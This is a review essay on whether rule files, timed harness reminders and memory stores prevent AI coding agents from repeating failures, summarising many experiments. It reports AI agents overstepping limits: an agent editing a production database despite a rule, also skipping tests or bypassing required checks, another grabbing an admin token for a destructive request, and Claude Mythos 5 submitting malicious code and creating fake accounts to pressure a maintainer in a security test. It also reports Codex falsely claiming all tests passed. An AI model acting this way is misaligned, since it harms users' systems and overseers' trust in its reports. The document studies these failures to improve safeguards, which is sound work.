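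Cai and colleagues examined 160 rule changes and measured how well the projects' files complied with each rule before and after the change. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%, so more than a quarter of what they checked still did not comply. The study had no comparison group, and developers who add a rule may also fix existing violations by hand, so the rule may not have caused all of the improvement.

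Replaying a failure with and without a new rule can isolate the rule's effect. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) replayed five failures from his own repository, running each three times with its fix and three times without. Two of the fixes were written rules, and neither made a measurable difference. One told the agent to expect routine jobs to take one to five minutes, because it had been predicting hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated by at least a factor of two in two of the three runs with the rule and two of the three without it. The other rule told the agent to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in all six runs, including the three without the rule.

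One rule didn't work and the other was unnecessary for that model, though a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed with three runs per condition. Without the comparison runs, the second rule would have looked like a complete success.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports an experiment resembling the PocketOS incident. Agents worked in small test repositories, some of which contained access tokens they were not supposed to use. In all five runs without a rule file, the coding tool OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found. In five runs with a one-page rule file, that token never reached the service. In one of those runs, though, the agent took an administrator's token from a backup file and tried to use it for a destructive request, which a filter outside the model blocked.

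Dhuri acknowledges that five runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. If the difference is real, the rule file greatly reduced the use of stray tokens, and the one remaining attempt was the kind that caused PocketOS to lose its database.

### When the agent had the rule and broke it

Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, an app for fans of live music, mostly with AI agents. On 2 April 2026 a concert had started but the app still listed it as "scheduled". He told Claude Code that the band was on stage and the app wasn't working. The agent fetched the address and password of the production database and changed the concert's status there directly (Meiklejohn, 2026, *The Feature That Has Never Worked*).

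The agent edited the database directly, even though its memory contained a rule that all database changes must go through migrations, and Meiklejohn had repeated that rule several times. Migrations are scripts that developers store with the code so that others can review them. The direct edit also spoiled the test of the repair, because it had already set the concert to "live" when Meiklejohn, who worked alone, needed to see whether the corrected code would do so by itself.

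When Meiklejohn asked why, the agent said it had put urgency first. That explanation is weak evidence on its own, but at other times he also saw the agent skip tests or bypass required checks after he reported that something was broken in production. Running the same task with and without the words about the band being on stage would show whether urgency was the cause.

He classed 19 of the 64 incidents in his log as cases where the agent knew a rule and broke it anyway. He concludes that written rules don't work and that only automatic checks have reduced his incidents. The log supports the second claim better than the first, because it records when the agent broke a rule but not when it followed one, so it can't show how often rules work. McMillan's comment rule raised compliance from zero to about two thirds, so written rules can have a strong effect. But 19 violations in a few weeks,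 at least one involving a production database, is far too many for a fix that is supposed to prevent a repeat.

Agents may also fail when they have the relevant facts. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

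*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario with a statement that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. The statement should have helped if the model had attacked because it took the target for part of the exercise, which was one obvious explanation. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

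The added sentence stated a fact rather than a prohibition, so the replay doesn't show that an explicit ban would have failed. The test also ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. But the result rules out the easiest fix, supplying the missing information. It also shows that a model's correct answer to a question about a rule or a harm is poor evidence of what the model will do during a task.

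### Do rule files make agents better at their work?

The largest experiments on rule files measure whether the agent completes its task, not whether a failure recurs. They are still useful, because an instruction that prevents one failure may not be worth adding if it makes the agent worse at everything else.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written their own rule files. Model-generated rule files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files did raise costs by 20% to 23%, because the agents explored more and ran more tests.

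The agents followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But following the instructions didn't help them solve the task. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, and attributes the agents' failures to a lack of coding skill rather than missing knowledge about the project.

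*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 software bugs that it solved on some attempts but not others. It solved 50% without rules and 63.8% with them, whether the rules were carefully chosen or drawn at random from other people's projects. The paper suggests that any page of instructions may nudge the model into working more carefully.

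That result is less solid than it looks. No single set of rules did significantly better than no rules. The researchers point out that all seven sets beat the 50% baseline, but all seven were compared with the same baseline runs, so an unluckily low baseline would make every set look good. In their next experiment, the baseline averaged 60.3% over three rounds of runs without rules. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore be chance.

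Zhang and colleagues then removed 18 rules one at a time and tested the agent on 35 tasks. Removing any one of three rules lowered performance by more than five points. All three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code." Removing any one of four others raised performance by more than five points, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style. The remaining 11 made little difference.

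Their advice is to write prohibitions and to be wary of positive directions. The developers in Cai's survey mostly add prohibitions already, but the evidence for the advice is thin. Only one of the 18 effects was significant on its own, and it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The neat division between the two kinds of rule also disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five.

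There is another reason not to rely on an added instruction after an incident. The prohibitions that helped were ones that kept the agent on task, so obeying them made success easier. But a rule against finishing a job without permission makes success harder, at least as the agent's task defines success, and the study of contribution rules found no compliance with rules of that sort.

### Do more rules weaken the old ones?

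Adding a line after every incident lengthens the file, and the new lines might weaken the existing ones. McMillan tested this by placing the comment rule in files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines. Compliance was 60%, 65%, 68% and 64%, with no significant trend. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the middle or the end made no detectable difference, and neither did splitting the instructions across several files.

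Even when McMillan added a second file that directly contradicted the instruction by banning comments of this kind inside functions, compliance stayed at 64%. The statistical evidence of no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction. For position and the number of files, the experiment can only rule out differences larger than about six points.

Other studies find that compliance falls as instructions accumulate. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a new analysis of 5,993 model-written reports, each of which had to use 10 to 500 specified keywords. With 10 keywords, all 24 model configurations followed at least 92% of the instructions. With 500, the best followed 69% and the worst 7%. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) varies the number of rules from 1 to 128 and finds that each doubling lowers the odds of compliance by roughly the same proportion. On that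 pattern, going from 10 rules to 20 would lower the odds by about the same proportion as going from 50 to 100.

As rules are added, the chance of following all of them falls faster than the chance of following each one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) distinguishes these two rates. If the instructions don't affect one another, the probabilities multiply, as with pass^k, so a model that follows each of 20 instructions 95% of the time follows all 20 only about 36% of the time. An operator with 20 rules from 20 incidents should therefore expect frequent violations of one rule or another, even if each rule works well by itself.

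In practice, instructions affect one another. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, identify tension between instructions as an important reason for the decline. In one example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a strict data format. Obeying that instruction led it to break four of the others, which it did not mention.

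These findings are probably compatible with McMillan's. He lengthened the file with ordinary project guidance and measured compliance with one rule that was easy to satisfy alongside the rest. In the keyword experiments, every instruction applied to the same piece of text. The number of rules that apply to the same action, and whether the agent can satisfy them together, seem to matter more than the length of the file. McMillan's results don't support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, but a short file is easier for people to check for contradictions, and rule files tend to grow unless someone prunes them.

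### What else a new instruction can change

A sensible rule can still do damage when combined with another. Dhuri's one-page file told agents to do exactly what the task asked. It also told them to add idempotency keys, which the tasks didn't ask for. These are labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, say, charging a customer twice. Three of the four agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. OpenAI's Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99% to 68%.

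Codex scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the file's length didn't cause the failure. The failure was also hard to spot from Codex's reports. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because they included the extra requirement. Dhuri hadn't planned the clash and noticed it only in the results, and an operator would probably discover one the same way.

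Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case, in which a prompt patch was one of the reasons users found Claude Code getting worse in March and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, which was about to be released, tended to write at length, so Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt. These capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more detail.

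Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, and the evaluations it chose showed no loss of quality. It released the new prompt with the model on 16 April. Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code, and as part of that work engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

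The original tests missed the problem because they didn't include the evaluation that revealed it. A loss of about 3% is also easy to mistake for ordinary variation between runs. The instruction caused the drop in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing that one line in an older prompt might not have revealed the problem.

Two unrelated changes made the complaints harder to interpret. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it on every later turn, so the model continued without the text that explained its earlier choices. The bug passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic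 didn't fix it until 10 April. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff will use the same version as the public. Anthropic also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md file to ensure that instructions written for one model reach only that model.

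## Does a reminder work better at the moment of risk?

It probably does, although experiments show more clearly that a reminder's wording matters than that its timing does.

A standing instruction is in the context even when the agent is not at risk. The harness inserts a timed reminder only when it detects a state that preceded an earlier failure, so it is among the last things the model reads before choosing its next action.

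*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the usual argument for reminding an agent at the moment of risk. It describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose system prompt tells it, for example, to always run the tests after an edit. Such instructions stay in the context as a session grows, but they influence the model less. OpenDev therefore runs eight detectors after each cycle to check for signs of trouble, such as the agent finishing too early. When a detector finds one, the harness repeats the relevant instruction just before the next decision. In early experiments, the model complied noticeably more often when the harness sent these reminders as user messages rather than system messages.

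It is hard to measure how much an instruction fades. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents corrective guidance at the start of 173 repeat attempts at customer-service tasks. At first 99% of runs complied, but only 71% had avoided any violation by the fifth tool call, and about half by the thirteenth. The share can only fall, because a run counts as non-compliant from its first violation onwards. Even if the instruction did not fade, a constant 5% risk of a violation at each step would reduce the share to 51% after 13 steps. Still, a timed reminder only has to work at the step that matters, rather than at every step like an instruction given at the start.

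### The parts of a timed reminder

Agarwal and Jain, who described the damaged SQLite database, call their timed interventions "runtime policies" and base each one on failures they observed. They define a policy as P = (E, G, A, R, S):

- E, the eligibility condition, reads the task description once and determines whether the policy applies to the task at all.
- G, the runtime condition, looks for the risky state. The harness can check it when the user submits a prompt, before each tool call, and when the agent tries to stop.
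- A, the intervention, either inserts an instruction or blocks the proposed tool call.
- R, the release condition, ends the intervention. Together with a limit on repeats, it keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop.
- S, the state, is the policy's running record of what the agent has done.

The main example is a task that requires a server to stay reachable. The agent writes the server, starts it from its own command-line session, sends it a test request and gets the right answer. The agent then reports that the work is finished. The server shuts down when the agent's session ends, so it is not running at the final check.

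For this policy, E matches phrases in the task description about a server or similar service that must keep running. S records whether the agent launched a server, whether it detached the server from its own session, and whether it tested the server with a later command. G is true if the agent tries to stop without having both detached and tested the server. The harness then makes the agent take another turn and inserts an instruction to relaunch the server in a new session and test it separately. The policy lets the agent stop once both steps are recorded, and it never gives the reminder more than once. In one recorded attempt, the agent followed the instruction and passed all seven tests.

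The server reminder can wait until the agent tries to stop, because the agent can still correct the mistake then. For the damaged database, the harness has to act before the tool call, so the policy blocks the command until a copy exists. A reminder at the end of the session would also have come too late for PocketOS, which lost its live data to a single request.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a system with a simpler trigger, in which the harness inserts a stored note when the agent first touches the file the note concerns. In two test runs, the note arrived at the right moment, with no false alarms in 75 checks. An agent that had to look up the same notes never did so in 114 turns. But every run passed its tests, with or without notes, so the experiment can't show whether a well-timed note prevents a failure.

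### Wording or interruption?

An agent that is about to finish may find its own mistake if the harness interrupts it, regardless of the message's content. To separate the effect of the interruption from that of the content, Agarwal and Jain used a sham reminder, like a placebo in a drug trial. It appeared on the same tasks and at the same events as the real reminder and was about as long, but contained only general advice to review the work.

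Agarwal and Jain ran Terra, the mid-priced of the three GPT-5.6 models, on 30 tasks under five conditions, with two attempts per task in each condition. Fourteen tasks were eligible for at least one policy, and no policy was supposed to trigger on the other 16. They set the policies, the tasks and the markers of the intended behaviour before running the experiment, and they randomised the order of the conditions.

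| Condition | Passed on 14 eligible tasks | Showed the intended behaviour | Passed on 16 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 of 28 | 11 of 24 | 20 of 32 |
| Real policies | 17 of 28 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 32 |
| Sham with the same timing | 10 of 28 | 13 of 24 | 19 of 32 |
| General instruction to verify the result | 11 of 28 | 14 of 24 | 16 of 32 |
| General request to reconsider | 12 of 28 | 12 of 24 | 18 of 32 |

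In the main comparison, also chosen in advance, the real policies did better than the sham on eligible tasks by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 46.4, p = 0.061). If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The interval excludes zero even though p is above the usual threshold of 0.05, because the two calculations use different methods and can disagree when there are only 14 tasks. The real policies also did better than no intervention, by 21.4 points (p = 0.032).

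The figures for behaviour are stronger evidence that the wording matters. The risky state arose about equally often in all five conditions, and the sham appeared in 26 of 28 eligible attempts. Yet the agent took the intended step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real policies and in no more than 14 of 24 under any other condition. These counts exclude four attempts per condition that the automatic check couldn't classify. Only 12 of the 22 attempts passed. For example, on a task that required rebuilding a program from its compiled version, the agent made the required comparison both times but couldn't write an equivalent program.

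The real policies never intervened on the 16 other tasks, so the difference of one pass on those tasks is chance. This is good evidence that the policies didn't interfere with unrelated work, but it doesn't show what would happen if a task wrongly triggered a policy.

Where a real policy blocked a command, the sham gave advice instead, because repeated blocking with no useful explanation could have left the agent stuck. The real policies therefore had an advantage beyond their wording on the database tasks. Excluding those tasks, the agent passed 13 of 24 attempts with the real policies and 8 with the sham, so the blocked database commands don't account for most of the difference.

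On the full benchmark of 87 tasks, the share passed on both attempts (pass^2) rose from 50.6% to 54.0% for Luna, the cheapest model, from 55.2% to 60.9% for Terra, and from 64.4% to 73.6% for Sol, the strongest. The share that Sol passed at least once barely changed, from 86.2% to 87.4%. The policies seem to have made Sol more dependable at tasks it could already do.

These results are less certain than the five-way comparison because the runs with and without policies took place on different dates and none of the gains in average success was statistically significant. Terra did better on 21 tasks and worse on 11, but its policies intervened on only 15 tasks, so at least 17 of those 32 changes happened without a reminder. Still, 10 of Terra's 11 additional passes came on the 14 eligible tasks, where a real effect should appear.

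The results also call for caution because Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs these policies. They have released the policies and the result of every attempt for others to check, but they developed the policies on the same benchmark they used to test them, and six of the 14 eligible tasks involve the server problem. The experiment is best understood as a replay that tests whether the same failures recur, and it doesn't show that the policies would catch similar failures in unfamiliar work.

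Every reminder in the study also helped the agent finish its task. After an incident like the one at PocketOS, the operator wants the agent to stop and ask for permission, and agents are bad at following standing instructions to do that. A well-timed reminder to stop and ask might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Does the timing itself matter?

None of the five conditions put the real wording in the context from the start, so the experiment can't show whether the same sentences would have worked as well in a rule file. Two other studies come closer to testing this.

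*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an agent's recent steps for failures such as invalid actions, endless loops and claims unsupported by the agent's observations. For loops and unsupported reasoning, it retrieves up to five lessons from a collection of earlier recoveries and adds them to the context. When the researchers also kept the whole collection in the context permanently, the average score fell from 0.364 to 0.296 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 0.651 to 0.599 on a set of website tasks. The lessons and timed reminders were unchanged, so the permanent copy lowered the scores.

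The researchers' explanation is that a lesson about recovering from a failure applies only while that failure is happening. An agent that always has "broaden the search if nothing relevant appears" in its context must judge at every step whether the advice applies, and is often wrong. In one example, an agent with several such lessons found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

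*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared a reminder that stayed in the context throughout a coding task with reminders that appeared only for the next decision. Both helped, but the timed ones generally helped more, and the combination helped most. This seems to conflict with the Sentry result, but the permanent reminder in *OPRD* was written from the test results of a failed attempt at the same task, so it was relevant throughout, whereas most of a general collection of lessons is irrelevant at any given moment. The permanent and timed reminders also differed in content, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of timing.

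Even a well-timed reminder may have no effect. Luo and colleagues started with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which followed only 45.8% of the reminders it received. Training it to follow them raised the share to 77.1%.

### When interrupting makes things worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a second model to predict when an agent was going to fail. It gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted a failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, these interruptions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rates of two other models fell much less or not at all.

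An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without interruptions, r the proportion of failing runs that they rescue, and d the proportion of successful runs that they derail, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The interruptions help only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs they rescue and d is the share of successful runs they derail. In a simulated household where the agent failed 89% of the time, they rescued about 12% of failing runs and derailed about 56% of successful ones. These rates imply a net gain of about 4.5 points, because there were few successful runs to derail. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the rates on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the interruptions, before deployment.

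This is why it helps to show a reminder only under a narrow runtime condition. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of runs and a reminder prevents half of those failures. If the reminder appears in every run, it causes more failures than it prevents once it derails more than about 0.5% of the runs that would otherwise succeed. If it appears only when the agent has reached the risky state, far fewer of those runs receive it. The formula counts all failures equally, but an operator might accept many derailed runs to avoid losing one database.

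Agarwal and Jain discarded several broad policies, including general instructions to verify more thoroughly, because runs tended to break when those policies intervened. An early version of the server policy intervened in 82 of 178 attempts because it treated any Python or Node script as a server. A policy about exact text replacement intervened in a chess task because of a phrase meaning "one per line". Testing policies on near-negative cases can find such errors before deployment.

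### Rescuing this run or preventing the next failure

A reminder can save the current run without making the next one safer. Sentry reports resolving 81.7% of the 939 failures it detected. The rate was 92.6% for invalid actions, where the environment accepts or rejects the corrected action. It was 64% for loops and stalled work and 70.2% for unsupported reasoning, where the same model that ran the agent judged whether it had recovered. Human reviewers agreed with 81.8% of a sample of those judgements.

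Some of those agents would have recovered anyway, so Ji and colleagues copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to offer guidance, then continued one copy with the guidance and one without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the guided runs and 33.5% of the unguided runs. The guided run ended with a higher score in 74 pairs, a lower score in 25, and the same score in 101. This is good evidence that the guidance helps agents recover during a run, but the experiment didn't measure its effect on later runs.

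Lessons from earlier failures helped the agent on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers collected lessons on 50 tasks, stopped adding to the collection, and tested the agent on 50 different tasks. The lessons raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.364 on WebShop and from 0.533 to 0.651 on the website tasks. These averages don't show whether any particular failure stopped recurring. A lesson about one company's access tokens may also apply to far fewer tasks than advice about getting out of a loop.

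After a failed run, AgentTether traces the failure back to an earlier decision and writes a correction, which the harness places at the start of the next attempt at the same task. It can also add reminders during the run if the agent drifts away from the correction. Of 123 tasks that Qwen3.7-max had failed, 85 succeeded within three further attempts with the full method, compared with 74 without the reminders and 53 without any guidance.

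In those figures, a task counts as repaired if any of the three retries succeeded, so they are closer to pass@k than to pass^k. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test the corrections on new tasks. Retrying requires a way to reset the environment, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible after a real deletion.

Reminders during the run had their clearest effect on banking tasks, the longest in the study. They repaired 13 tasks that guidance at the start had not, but failed to repair 3 that it had. The agent received about 11 reminders per task in the group of 13 and 29 in the group of 3. In those 3 tasks, warnings kept appearing around an action the agent needed to take, and it sometimes made a new plan instead of taking the action.

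## Can the agent remember the incident and avoid repeating it?

Sometimes it can. Agents with a memory store often succeed when they retry a task they have just failed. They are much worse at applying the lesson to a different task, and some stored lessons make them fail at tasks they could already do. The main experiments on agent memory measure how many tasks agents complete, mostly in simulations, and don't test whether a particular harmful incident recurs.

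### The life of a memory entry

The harness loads a rule file in every session, but a memory entry usually reaches the agent only if a search picks it out. For an entry about the PocketOS deletion to prevent another one, six things have to go right:

1. A person or a model judges that the run failed.
2. A person or a model works out why, and writes a lesson.
3. The harness stores the lesson so that it survives later edits.
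4. On a later task, the harness retrieves the lesson from among all the others.
5. The agent recognises that the lesson applies.
6. The agent acts on it.

Judging, writing and storing happen once, and a person can check the result by reading the entry. Retrieval, recognition and action have to work again on every task. If each of those three succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the entry would do its job with probability

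0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of the time. Suppose the agent makes the mistake in 10% of runs without the entry. It would still make it in about 2.7% of runs with the entry, or 27 times in a thousand. The 90% is only an illustration, and the real rates vary a lot between systems.

After a serious incident, people already know that the run failed. Systems that learn automatically need a model to judge whether each run failed, and that model is often wrong. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a model to label each run as a success or a failure, and it was right 72.7% of the time on a set of online shopping tasks.

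Working out the cause is harder. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the lessons agents drew from failed runs. Qwen3.5-27B, using ReasoningBank's method in the simulated household ALFWorld, identified the wrong cause in 46.5% of the reviewed updates. In 32.6%, the lesson dropped a condition or was stated with too much certainty. For example, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page." GPT-5.6 Sol, using a different method, still identified the wrong cause in 31% of its updates. Nobody had told these agents the right answer, or even that they had failed, so a lesson based on a proper review should be more accurate.

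Most systems retrieve entries by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and selecting the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the current request. This finds similar text, which isn't always the relevant text. *Keep It InMind* (2026) uses the example of a cat owner who asks about lilies, which are toxic to cats. A search for what could make lilies dangerous to this user doesn't find the stored fact about the cat, because the query and the fact aren't similar. A search for "does the user keep a cat?" would find it, but the agent would have to think of cats first.

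A lesson about deleting storage volumes has little to do with the routine task PocketOS's agent was doing, so a memory search at the start of the session could easily miss it. Searching again before each risky action would be more likely to find the lesson, and would make the memory entry work much like a timed reminder.

When a memory entry has no effect, an operator can find out which step failed. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes a test for cases such as an assistant recommending a picnic in an open field despite having a record of the user's pollen allergy. The researchers first put the original conversation into the context. If the assistant then answered correctly, the search had failed. If not, they stated the allergy outright. If the assistant now answered correctly, it had failed to extract the fact from the conversation. If it still recommended the picnic, it had failed to act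 on a fact it had been told.

The same test works when replaying an incident. If the agent deletes the volume even with the lesson pasted into its context, a better memory search won't help. This may have been the problem with Meiklejohn's agent, which edited a live database despite having a rule against it in memory.

### What the main methods store

*Reflexion* (2023) introduced a method that later systems built on. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the context for the next attempt. After 12 rounds, agents' success rate in ALFWorld was 22 percentage points higher than that of strong baselines.

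ReasoningBank carries lessons from one task to others. Each entry in its store has a title, a one-sentence description, and content that describes the strategy or pitfall. After every task, a model classifies the run as a success or failure and writes several entries, using different instructions for each outcome. The harness adds these entries to the store. Before the next task, it retrieves the entries from the most similar past tasks and puts them into the system prompt.

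On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, giving the agent lessons from its past runs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successful runs only, and 49.7% when lessons from failed runs were added. The judge that labels runs as successes or failures can make some mistakes without much effect, since simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results.

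*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, which keeps a long "playbook" of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One model role does the tasks, another extracts lessons from the results, and a third turns those lessons into small additions, which ordinary code merges into the playbook.

The small additions are meant to prevent what the paper calls context collapse. An earlier system had a model rewrite its entire memory after each task. At one step the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7% on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. At the next step the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and the agent's score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory. An agent allowed to condense its own memory could lose the lesson from an incident in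 the same way.

ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4%, but it depends on reliable feedback. When the agent learned while labelling items in financial reports, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% with access to the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them.

Newer models seem to gain less from memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) tested several memory methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks. The agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 80.3% with ExpeL, an older method that keeps a list of rules drawn from past runs, and 81.7% with ReasoningBank. On four of the eight sets, ReasoningBank did worse than no memory. The test may understate ReasoningBank's benefit, because each method built its memory once beforehand, while ReasoningBank normally keeps adding to its memory.

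### Retrying a task and learning for the next one

A lesson from a failed task can help an agent succeed when it retries that task without helping it on any other. To separate the two effects, Zhao and Zhang's team collected tasks that a given model had failed in all three attempts. The agent worked through them and updated its memory, its written skills or its harness after each failure. The researchers then had it retry the failed task and tested it on a separate set of tasks it had never seen.

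Across ten models and four simulated environments, the agents recovered some of the tasks they had failed, but their scores on unseen tasks rose little and sometimes fell. Extending the series to 800 tasks didn't change this. Incorrect lessons were only part of the problem. When the researchers kept only the lessons they had checked by hand, agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks, but in four of five configurations they did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. The correct lessons were too specific to the steps and conditions of the original task.

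This makes a replay of the original incident an especially flattering test for a memory entry.

Agents that learned from successful runs improved more on unseen tasks than agents that learned only from failures. The comparison is imperfect because the successful runs came from different and easier tasks. If the difference is real, it would help explain why the lessons in Ji and colleagues' Sentry study, which came from successful recoveries, did carry over to new tasks. ReasoningBank also used lessons from successes and added lessons from failures to them.

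*Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the contribution of failures. Its system, MERIT, has a model write database queries and correct the ones that give wrong results. If a correction works, MERIT stores the failed query with the successful one. If seven attempts all fail, it stores the last change the model tried as one that didn't work. Later repairs can draw on up to three successful corrections and one failed attempt.

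MERIT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 66.3% to 69.8% on one benchmark and from 47.4% to 48.4% on another. Removing the failed attempts from memory lowered accuracy by 0.13 and 0.09 points, well within the variation between runs. Nearly all of the benefit came from verified corrections, because a correction shows the model what to do, while a failed attempt rules out only one of a great many wrong queries.

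*Experience Memory Graph* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a failed run with an expert's successful run and stores the differences, such as an action to add or remove. Agents with these corrections did better in a single attempt than agents that used written reflections.

An account of how PocketOS lost its data would therefore make a weak memory entry by itself. A better entry would describe the correct procedure, such as finding out which environment uses a volume and then waiting for approval. The operator would confirm in a replay that the procedure works. Keeping the details of the particular system also seems worthwhile, because when MERIT could use only corrections from other databases, its accuracy fell by 0.9 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other.

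### How a wrong lesson can regenerate itself

Deleting a bad lesson may not fully remove it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of stored experience. A trajectory is the record of a run, including the task, the agent's actions and observations, and whether it succeeded. An abstraction is a rule, summary or skill that a model has inferred from such records. An abstraction can be false even though the trajectories behind it accurately record what happened, including any foolish actions by the agent.

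Suppose an agent loses a database's log by opening the file too early, and wrongly concludes that the repair tool deleted the log. It stores the rule "never use the repair tool." Later agents follow the rule and try to repair databases by hand, sometimes successfully. A model that extracts lessons from those runs sees successful agents avoiding the tool, and writes a new rule, "repair databases by hand." If the operator then deletes the original rule, the new rule remains, and so do the runs that could produce another. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

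They looked for signs of the loop by flagging any abstraction whose presence was associated with a success rate at least five points lower. In most of the six settings, abstractions with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This is consistent with the loop but doesn't prove it, because hard tasks could lower the scores of both generations even if no error passed between them.

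Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the trajectories and throws away the abstractions. For each new task, the harness chooses one of four modes:

- give the agent the records of similar runs as they are;
- have a model extract patterns of action from successful runs;
- have it write a general strategy from successful runs;
- have it write warnings from failed runs, with one success for contrast.

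The agent uses the resulting guidance for that task only, and the harness then discards it. To choose a mode, the harness looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each mode a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of past tasks the harness looked up, and n is the number of those that used the mode. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. The square root is larger for modes with few trials, so the harness keeps testing them instead of settling on a mode that did well early.

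Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong lesson can still influence later lessons through the trajectories. But keeping a wrong lesson in the store won't by itself cause any agent to receive it twice.

They tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, on the simulated shop WebShop, and on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based elementary science experiments. Agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and after each round the researchers froze the memory and tested it on separate tasks. The table gives the percentage of those separate tasks completed after the last round, averaged over three repetitions.

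| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
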